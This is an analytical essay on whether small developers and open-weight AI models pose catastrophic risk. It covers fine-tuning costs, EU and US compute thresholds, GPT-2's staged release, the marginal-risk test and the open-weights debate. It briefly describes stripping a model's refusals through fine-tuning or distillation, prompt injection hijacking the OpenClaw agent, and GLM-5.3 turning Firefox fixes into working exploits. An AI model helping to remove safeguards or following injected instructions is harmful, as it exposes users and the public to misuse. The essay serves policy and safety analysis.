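By late 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were training some of the most capable models in the world. Both were already among the four largest projects in 2020 and were active on safety. Hardly any of the other 70 projects in the 2020 inventory became important. A rough check is to compare the inventory with the list of 36 major providers of AI models that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) starts from. Only Google (through DeepMind), OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Baidu and Numenta appear in both, and none of them was among the 30 smallest projects.

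So each of those 30 was right if it thought its chance of building dangerous AI was negligible. A month of safety testing would have been a substantial burden and would almost certainly have prevented nothing.

Thirty failures alone can't show how small each project's chance was. If each had a 5% chance of reaching the frontier, there would still be a 21% chance that all 30 fell short. The projects' resources and methods are better evidence. They had few people and little money, and many used methods other than deep learning, which produced today's leading models by training large neural networks.

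The inventory was much less successful at identifying which developers would become important. GCRI left out most deep-learning projects because there were too many to review and researchers disagreed about whether such work could lead to AGI. It looked for AGI projects at Amazon and Alibaba and found none, but both companies have since released prominent open-weight models. The list also omits EleutherAI, which had started that July. Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI did not exist yet.

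DeepMind began as a start-up in 2010, four years before Google bought it for $650 million. A project that succeeds soon stops being small, so most projects on any list of small ones will be those that haven't succeeded. GCRI's researchers acknowledged that the first AGI might still come from a small, underfunded group that got lucky.

### How far open-weight models trail the leaders

Most of the small projects of 2020 were building their own systems, but a small team in 2026 can download an open-weight model. How close such a team comes to the leading models therefore depends mainly on how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

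The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were three months behind the leading models on average. For January to May 2026, it put the gap at four months.

The gap is wider for some abilities that matter for misuse. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind in cyberattack and defence. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model at such tasks, comparable to the closed models of six or seven months earlier. The newest measurement, from December 3, 2026, is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days open-weight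 models took to match earlier leading scores. It puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

The gaps behind these averages change over time. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes OpenAI and DeepSeek as having comparable models in early 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic pulled ahead a few months later, and then an update to DeepSeek's model brought it close to theirs again.

It is less clear whether the gap is closing. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a person would need. It puts open models about 4.4 months behind, but finds that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, the open models would catch up in less than a year. In Epoch AI's averages, however, the gap grew slightly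 between 2025 and 2026.

The companies behind the best open-weight models are not small developers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, the file would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than any home computer's graphics card can hold. A three-person team would have to rent a group of specialised chips to run it.

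A team that can't afford to rent chips has to use smaller models, but these also improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from at most a year earlier. A small budget may therefore put a developer several months behind, but it no longer keeps all dangerous AI out of hobbyists' reach.

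### What a small team can do with somebody else's model

The cost of reaching a given level of ability has fallen fast. In January 2025, Epoch AI described DeepSeek-R1 as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Its estimates of the computing that went into training different models show a similar change:

| Model | Released | Estimated training operations | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
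| GPT-4 (closed) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated (open) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with little more than a quarter of the computing used for GPT-4, and the model scored 22 points higher. It also came within two points of GPT-5, which was released five months earlier, with less than a tenth of the computing. However, the computing figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and computing is only part of what a model costs. A training run of this size is still far beyond the chemistry team's reach.

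Modifying a trained model takes far less computation than training one from scratch. Suppose a small team takes a model that uses 30 billion parameters to process each word, and fine-tunes it on 100 million words of chemistry papers. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each word, so the fine-tuning takes 6 × 30 billion × 100 million, or 1.8 × 10^19 operations. The original training of Kimi K2.5 took about 300,000 times as many. Chips with a combined speed of 400 trillion useful operations a second would finish the fine-tuning in about half a day.

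Distillation gives a team some of a stronger model's abilities without access to its weights. The team pays for the stronger model's answers to thousands of questions, along with any visible reasoning, and trains its own model on them. It doesn't have to pay for the research that made those answers possible. The new model usually stays weaker than the one it imitates, so distillation is better for catching up than for taking the lead.

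What a model learns from a stronger model's answers depends on the questions the team asks. A stronger model that refuses to discuss nerve agents won't supply any answers about them, but the new model will learn to refuse only if the team includes those refusals in its training examples. A team that collected only chemistry problems and their solutions could produce a model that was good at chemistry but had never learned to refuse, without intending to remove a safeguard.

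Open-weight models can already do real damage cheaply. When programmers fix a security flaw in a browser, the fix is often public before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks only required a user to click a link. A browser attack is much less serious than a catastrophe, but none of the 30 smallest projects of 2020 had anything close to that capability.

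A flaw in a popular model can also reach many developers at once. Cen and colleagues tried to map who depends on whom. Their program searches the web month by month for news about the 36 model providers, and a language model picks out the relationships described on each page. By October 2026 they had more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations. These include investors, competitors and regulators, not just organisations that build on the providers' models, and more than half appear in fewer than three records.

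The map also leaves out most of the people who matter here, because it covers organisations and finds them through news articles, press releases and company blogs. A volunteer who publishes under a username would rarely appear. One IBM language model has 146 descendants on Hugging Face, which is a better indication of how far a single component can spread. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, such as weaknesses that let attackers get around its safeguards. The publisher of an open-weight model can't make anyone install a corrected version, whereas a company that runs a closed model on its own servers can fix a flaw for everybody at once.

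Small developers therefore differ from one another much more than they did in 2020. A developer that trains a model from scratch is still very unlikely to build anything dangerous, but one that modifies a leading open-weight model starts only months behind the most capable models. It can estimate its own risk only as well as it understands the model it started from. Most of the danger would exist without the modification, so it matters how much a release adds to what people could already do.

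### Laws that set duties by size

Legislators have mostly required precautions from the few leading developers. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

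Providers of general-purpose models below the threshold have lighter duties, mainly to document how the models work. The Act waives much of this documentation for providers who publish a model's weights under a free and open licence, though they must still summarise the training data and respect copyright. The waiver does not apply to open-weight models above the threshold.

Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, somebody who modifies a model counts as its provider under the EU's AI Act only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Kimi K2.5, a third would be about 1.9 × 10^24 operations, or 100,000 times what the chemistry team used. The team could remove all of the model's refusals and still have no duties under this part of the Act.

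California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Developers above it must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

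New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a leading one if the computing cost more than $5 million, so it would still have left out a three-person team. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments included the same $500 million revenue threshold and a starting date of January 1, 2027.

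There are good reasons to exempt small developers. Testing costs a three-person team about as much as it costs a large laboratory, so requiring the same tests of everyone would shut down many small teams, most of which make nothing dangerous. Regulators can also keep track of a few companies far more easily than thousands of volunteers. GCRI, whose inventory found that the largest projects had over 100 times the staff of the smallest, also suggested that policy might do best to focus on the larger ones.

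Duties on leading developers also protect people from some of the risks small developers create. If a laboratory must test its model before publishing the weights, it can check, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, what the model does once someone has stopped it refusing harmful requests. That one test would cover thousands of later modifications, but not those that add dangerous knowledge the laboratory never thought to look for.

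A computing threshold is convenient because a developer can work out before training whether it will apply. But a fixed number goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 is above the EU's threshold, while Kimi K2.5, a far more capable model, is below it, as are DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss-120b. Even GPT-5 would fall below California's threshold if the speculative estimate of its training compute is right. A threshold can also become too strict by covering models that no longer stand out.

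The European Commission can change the threshold and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions. Updating the threshold would bring more laboratories under the rules, but no plausible threshold based on computing would cover half a day of fine-tuning. To reach small developers, lawmakers would have to base legal duties on what developers do, such as publishing a version of a capable model with its refusals removed.

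### Whether careless developers are too weak to be dangerous

One reason not to worry about the developers these laws exempt is that the careless ones may be the least capable. A team that doesn't test its work probably makes other mistakes too, and it may struggle to attract good engineers, investors and customers. The 2020 inventory is consistent with this. OpenAI and DeepMind were both active on safety and went on to train some of the world's most capable models, while none of the four dismissive projects did. But six projects are a very small sample, and differences in size and money explain the results at least as well.

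The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes the opposite view on a page titled *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*. It argues that cutting corners is often a way to compete. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers knew of a flaw in the 737 MAX's flight controls and played it down, and two crashes killed 346 people. Yet both companies remain giants. In July 2025, xAI won a contract with the US Department of Defense the same week that news outlets reported on its chatbot's praise for Hitler.

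These examples show that a company can be both careless and strong, but not that carelessness made it strong, because people would have forgotten a careless carmaker that went bankrupt. The companies are also all large, so the examples support regulating the leading laboratories more than worrying about a team of three.

Careless small developers tend to be less skilled, but this matters less than it used to. In 2020, a careless hobbyist could release only a program he had written himself. In 2026, he can publish a version of a model that was close to the leading models a few months earlier, and his lack of skill limits only what he adds to it.

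## How open models are released

The replaceability argument had an early test in 2019, when OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a language model that wrote more coherent text than any before it. Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, recounts the episode using interviews with people who built, copied or criticised the model.

### GPT-2 and the people who copied it

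OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, but published only a small version with 117 million parameters. It withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion, because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. In May it said it would release larger versions in stages, to give people time to study each one and see how others used it. OpenAI's staff weren't sure that GPT-2 was dangerous, but they also wanted researchers to get used to caution before more powerful models arrived, and they wanted to act before Google or another laboratory published something similar in the usual way.

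OpenAI's plan depended on everyone else who could build such a model. Most of the methods were public, and the computing power cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000. The next year, nearly 500 organisations had papers at a single leading conference, so OpenAI could hardly negotiate with everyone who might copy its work.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany who helped found EleutherAI a year later, announced that he had replicated the largest version and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and used about $43,000 worth of computing that Google gave him. He assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and its secrecy had made copying the model more attractive to him.

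Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team, called Leahy and told him how propagandists might use GPT-2. Leahy then took the danger more seriously, but still leaned towards publishing. Next he spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. Shlegeris told him that releasing the model probably wouldn't do much harm, but that laboratories would one day need time to make far more dangerous systems safe, and GPT-2 was an early chance to make that kind of caution normal. Leahy agreed at once and didn't publish.

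A small developer can therefore accept that its own model is nearly harmless and still hold it back. Leahy did so because of the example he would set, which is one of the side effects that Glover thought could justify refusing. Leahy had also overestimated his model, which turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2.

Other developers soon published models despite his example. In August, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model roughly as good as the largest GPT-2. They wanted to show that staged release couldn't stop an attacker, and Gokaslan thought a patient attacker could train such a model for under $10,000. In September, the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model that was easier to steer. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had withheld the largest version of Grover, its similar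 model for writing fake news. The team now published that version and gave the availability of other models as a reason. OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 in November, and one of its senior employees told Shevlane that the copies had contributed to the decision.

Each release gave the next developer a better reason to publish, as in Glover's spirals. The replaceability argument, that someone else would release such a model anyway, was weak in February, when nobody outside OpenAI had one, but it was close to true by November.

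Several companies followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face trained its own version and promised not to release a larger model before OpenAI did. AI21 thought people exaggerated the danger but held back out of respect for colleagues who had considered it carefully. NVIDIA published the code for an even larger model but not the weights. Shevlane points out that companies employ lawyers and press officers who worry about scandal, and that they can review and block their researchers' publications. University departments rarely have that power over their staff, and nobody could block Leahy from publishing.

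Google could have slowed the copying, because it provided computing for Leahy, the Brown students, Grover and Salesforce. Gokaslan said Google did this because papers on large models advertised its chips. After Leahy attracted attention, Google's team asked the Brown students to publish quietly. The students might have found computing elsewhere, but a supplier that asked about risks before giving away $43,000 worth of computing would have reached people OpenAI couldn't.

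Shevlane calls the staged release of GPT-2 a partial success because, for about four to seven months, a malicious person could not have downloaded a model comparable to the full version. OpenAI reported in November that the feared wave of machine-written disinformation had not appeared.

### Who looked for the dangers

OpenAI did most of the research into GPT-2's risks itself. It also gave four outside research groups access to the model under contract, to study disinformation, use by extremists, bias, and ways to detect text the model generated. In April 2019, a member of OpenAI's policy team warned a colleague that they had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions. A three-person team working alone could hardly expect to do better than a laboratory with its own policy team.

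Many AI researchers thought that studying OpenAI's model was their job, and that thousands of people could do it if OpenAI published the model. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, believed that withholding a model was the greatest danger because nobody could then build defences against it. His team found that Grover was good at detecting its own fake news. But a graduate student at Berkeley, who also favoured openness, admitted that by the time researchers have shown that people can misuse a published model, it is too late to withhold it.

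AI researchers also lacked some of the expertise needed. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that they could help detect machine-written text, but had no idea how someone might use such text to topple a government in East Africa. Disinformation specialists would know more about that.

OpenAI's restrictions also encouraged some of the copying. The Grover team and the Brown students both wanted to study GPT-2, and built their own models when they couldn't get the access they needed. A lab that wants others to hold back may therefore have to share more with researchers it trusts.

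### The marginal-risk test

Some of OpenAI's critics thought that GPT-2 was too small an advance to be worth withholding. One mocked the idea that it was dangerous, noting that it had improved on the previous best score on a standard test by only 0.8 points. The underlying argument is that a developer should answer for the marginal risk of a release, not for everything people can do with AI.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to assess marginal risk in six steps. The chemistry team could apply them like this:

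1. Identify the threat. The team might consider a person with some laboratory training who wants to make a nerve agent.
2. Estimate the existing risk. Such a person can already use textbooks, search engines and other models.
3. List the existing defences, such as controls on the sale of certain chemicals.
4. Look for evidence of what the new model adds. The team could compare how well people plan the work with and without it.
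5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition, for instance by controlling more chemicals.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

How much risk open models add depends on the kind of harm. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. But open image models added considerably to the problem of fake sexual images, because they let people without special skills depict a particular person. Six of seven earlier studies of misuse had left out part of the analysis and so couldn't show on their own that open models increased the risk.

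The test's defenders think it is fair because banning a model that only repeats information already in libraries would protect nobody, and because the test applies the same standard to closed models, whose safeguards sometimes fail. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took a similar approach in a 2024 report to the president. The agency found that open weights bring less wealthy developers into AI, weaken a few companies' control of the market and let users keep their data private, but could also endanger national security and public safety. It recommended that the government monitor these risks but not yet restrict open weights.

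Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't weigh a release's risks against its benefits and can't detect dangers nobody has thought of. They also left out scenarios in which AI takes over. The test's results can also go out of date quickly. Just over two years after they judged the added risk from automated flaw-finding to be low, GLM-5.3 was producing its cheap attacks on Firefox.

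### When every release passes

Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 5% to the existing risk. If 20 developers in turn each add 5%, the risk grows to 1.05^20, or 2.65 times its original level, even though every release passed. A single developer could also exploit the rule by taking smaller steps. A model that would add 48% to the risk in one release would fail, but eight successive versions that each added 5% would all pass and together have the same effect.

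The risk grows this way only if each release adds something new. If all 20 models give an attacker the same help, the first may add 5% and the others almost nothing, so the test rightly allows the later releases. The objection is strongest when models keep improving, as open-weight models have.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) use marginal risk in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* but accept this objection. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, produced the framework jointly. They warn that small increases can compound even when each release looks acceptable, and advise developers to check periodically whether the total has grown too large. One way to do this is to measure every release against the same fixed baseline. If the limit were 50% above the risk at the start of the year, and each release raised the current risk by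 5%, eight releases would pass and the ninth would fail. The ninth developer could fairly complain that its model was no worse than the first, so the developers would need a way to share the allowance.

The baseline for assessing a new open model changes as other models are released. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI compared it with earlier open-weight models. A year later, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared a new model, Beam, with twelve open models, including gpt-oss. The report rated Beam's effect as "Limited" in all four risk categories: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. That may well be right, but a series of such ratings wouldn't show how much the risk had grown since 2025.

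Some critics reject the marginal risk test entirely, arguing that a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic isn't excused because another laboratory is equally careless. They are right that it isn't excused, but a correct marginal calculation doesn't excuse it either. If accidents at the two laboratories are independent, the second raises the monthly chance of a pandemic from 1% to 1.99%, adding nearly all of its own 1% risk.

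The critics have a stronger case when any one developer would be enough to create the danger. Suppose that each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and that the first such AI has a 90% chance of being unsafe. The chance of extinction is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three. The third developer adds only 2.9 percentage points, and each of the others can say the same if it assumes that its two rivals will carry on. If all three stopped, the 89.3% risk would disappear. The marginal calculation is correct for a developer acting alone, but it is no use for deciding what the three should agree to do.

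Leading laboratories have put similar reasoning into their rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy said that the company might lower its safeguards in such a case because its own contribution to the risk would be small. The company promised to acknowledge the total risk and to press the US government to regulate.

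Public notice at least lets outsiders add up the adjustments. But if several laboratories had such clauses, each could respond to the previous laboratory's adjustment by making a small one of its own.

### What developers test and report

OpenAI tested gpt-oss against both a fixed limit and other open-weight models. Even after OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that was itself below the company's "High" risk level for biology and cyberattacks. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. Both findings contributed to the decision to release it. The objection that small increases add up doesn't apply to a fixed limit like the "High" level, because the limit doesn't change when rivals release models.

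CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe* reports that within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. The companies may have judged their models safe, but outsiders had no way to check.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, one from each of ten organisations. They looked for five kinds of safeguard that matter especially for open weights:

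| Safeguard | Families whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | None |
| Testing what people could do by modifying the model | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Releasing the model in stages | None |
| Making copies of the model traceable | None |

Alibaba's Qwen3 report has between one and three sentences on the first safeguard and nothing on the others. Alibaba has published a separate model that screens Qwen3's inputs and outputs, but anyone who downloads Qwen3 can choose not to use it. The DeepSeek-R1 report mentions none of the five safeguards. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 has a safety section, which describes tests of how the model responds to harmful requests. These tests are useful for ordinary users, but they don't show what the model could do for someone who had removed its safeguards.

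A larger audit had a similar result. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the testing standards the paper proposed, and most met none.

Both reviews depend on what developers publish, and Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may have used a safeguard without mentioning it. The reviews also don't show why developers report so little. But the table's sample includes Alibaba, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, so being small can't be the main reason.

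Some developers have done more. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes pre-release tests of a Swiss open model in five languages. To assess malicious uses, the team also tested versions with the safeguards removed and gave early access to a security company and two Swiss government laboratories. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers tests of a Meta model for two catastrophic outcomes: people with low or moderate skill getting chemical or biological weapons of medium impact, and highly skilled people getting biological weapons of high impact.

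Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages because the model could be used in attacks. According to Tse and colleagues, the company's vetted security partners tried it first, then other users got access through the company's servers, and the weights came last. GPT-2's staged release didn't prevent copies for long, partly because many groups could afford to train one. Far fewer could afford to train a rival to GLM-5.3, so delay may achieve more now, at least until another large company publishes an equally capable model.

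A small team can't do most of this. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main ways to test for misuse: automated questions and tasks, experts who try to get dangerous help from the model, and trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't. The chemistry team could probably manage only the first. Automated tests are easy to repeat, but they don't closely reproduce how somebody would work with a model over weeks.

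A better option for small teams is to filter the training data. Users can undo a model's refusal training far more easily than they can restore knowledge it never had. Casper and colleagues report that several studies greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology by filtering training data, although one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields than for narrow topics, and a user can still supply the missing facts through a search tool. Even so, the chemistry team could leave out papers about toxic agents. This might take an afternoon, and would prevent the team from adding the most obviously dangerous knowledge itself.

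### GPT-4chan and OpenClaw

Individuals have also made releases that drew wide attention. In June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and popular YouTuber, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model from EleutherAI, on posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racism. He let bots running the new model, GPT-4chan, post thousands of messages on the board without telling its users. He also put the model on Hugging Face, which first restricted access and then disabled downloads.

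Hundreds of researchers signed a statement of protest organised by Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University. The signatories accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as learning to detect it, but saw none for deploying the model among people who didn't know what it was. Kilcher told The Verge that deploying it was a prank and that his bots' posts were among the mildest on 4chan. He also said he had limited how much they posted and was not sharing their code.

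Kilcher judged his bots by what they added to a board already full of abuse, which is a marginal-risk argument. He didn't say that a catastrophe was too unlikely to matter, and his critics didn't accuse him of risking one. The episode is better evidence that, as with the face-swapping project, a hosting site and other developers could penalise an individual whom no regulator was watching, but only after people had downloaded copies.

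OpenClaw is an agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version under another name in November 2025, as a personal project. Users install it on their own computers and can let it read their files, run commands and send messages for them. By the end of January 2026 it was one of the most popular new projects on GitHub.

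Steinberger acknowledged OpenClaw's security risks. The project's documentation warns that no setup is perfectly secure. In January he wrote that security was a priority, but that nobody in the industry had solved prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a message or web page take control of an agent. He also called OpenClaw a hobby project that needed careful configuration and wasn't meant for non-technical users. When he announced in February that he was joining OpenAI, he wrote that he wanted to build an agent even his mother could use, and that this would require much more thought about safety.

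These statements leave much of the responsibility with users, who decide what the agent can reach. That is reasonable for programmers who understand the warning, but a popular free program will also attract people who don't. A developer who knows this can choose safer default settings for them.

### The dispute over open weights

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, argues for openness. He says nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. In his view, the only way to prevent misuse would be to limit the public to a restricted service while a few companies kept the full models. If AI became extremely powerful, he argues, those companies could become more powerful than any state, and others would try to steal their models. Howard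 would rather regulate how people use AI, and give the many people who want to defend society the same tools as the few who want to attack it.

Howard also argues that developing a model can't be harmful in itself, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. That is a weak reason to leave releases unrestricted. Laws against murder already cover somebody who uses a model to make a nerve agent, but punishment comes too late for the victims and may not deter somebody willing to die. The argument about power is much stronger, because it concerns a danger that restrictions could make worse.

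In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert (2026), who founded the open-source web publishing system Drupal, argues that each party should answer for what it controls. Model developers control testing and release, websites that host models control what they check and display, and companies that build products control what the AI can access. He compares this with road safety, where carmakers, drivers and bars each have their own duties. Unlike Howard, he would therefore regulate developers as well as users.

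Buytaert would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the release would make mass death or similar harm much easier than closed models and other tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he thought one eventually would. Because that condition considers only the risk each release adds, it could allow every release in a long series if each adds only a modest amount. The second condition applies the replaceability argument to policy. That argument is more convincing from a government than from a single developer, because a government can also restrain the developer's domestic rivals and negotiate with other countries.

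*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argues that sharing has been good for most software and most AI, but will be too dangerous for some highly capable models, at least at first. Programmers can often fix a flaw in ordinary open-source software quickly, and users install the new version. Flaws in AI models are harder to find and repair, and a person who wants to exploit a flaw has no reason to install the fixed version.

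Seger and colleagues think developers could get many of the benefits in other ways, such as releasing models in stages, giving researchers and auditors deeper access, and letting the public take part in decisions. They admit these alternatives have shortcomings. Howard could reply that a company that grants access can also refuse it, as the Grover team found.

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that delay gives defenders time to use the best closed models to prepare before similar cyberattack abilities become available without the same safeguards.

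*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that releasing the weights of future models that could help people cause pandemics would do $100 billion to $1 trillion of expected damage a year. That corresponds to roughly 100,000 expected deaths a year, with each life valued at $1 million to $10 million. To justify the release, open weights would have to add about 0.1% to 1% to GDP beyond what the same model would contribute if its developer kept the weights private, which the essay describes as unlikely. The estimate applies only to models at a certain level of capability and assumes that society hasn't yet built better defences against pandemics, so it isn't an argument against today's small releases.

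The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. After more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting a ban. According to Buytaert, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

People still disagree about who must produce evidence when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. Buytaert would make a government prove that a model is dangerous before blocking its release, while Seger and colleagues want developers of highly capable models to assess the risk rigorously before releasing them.
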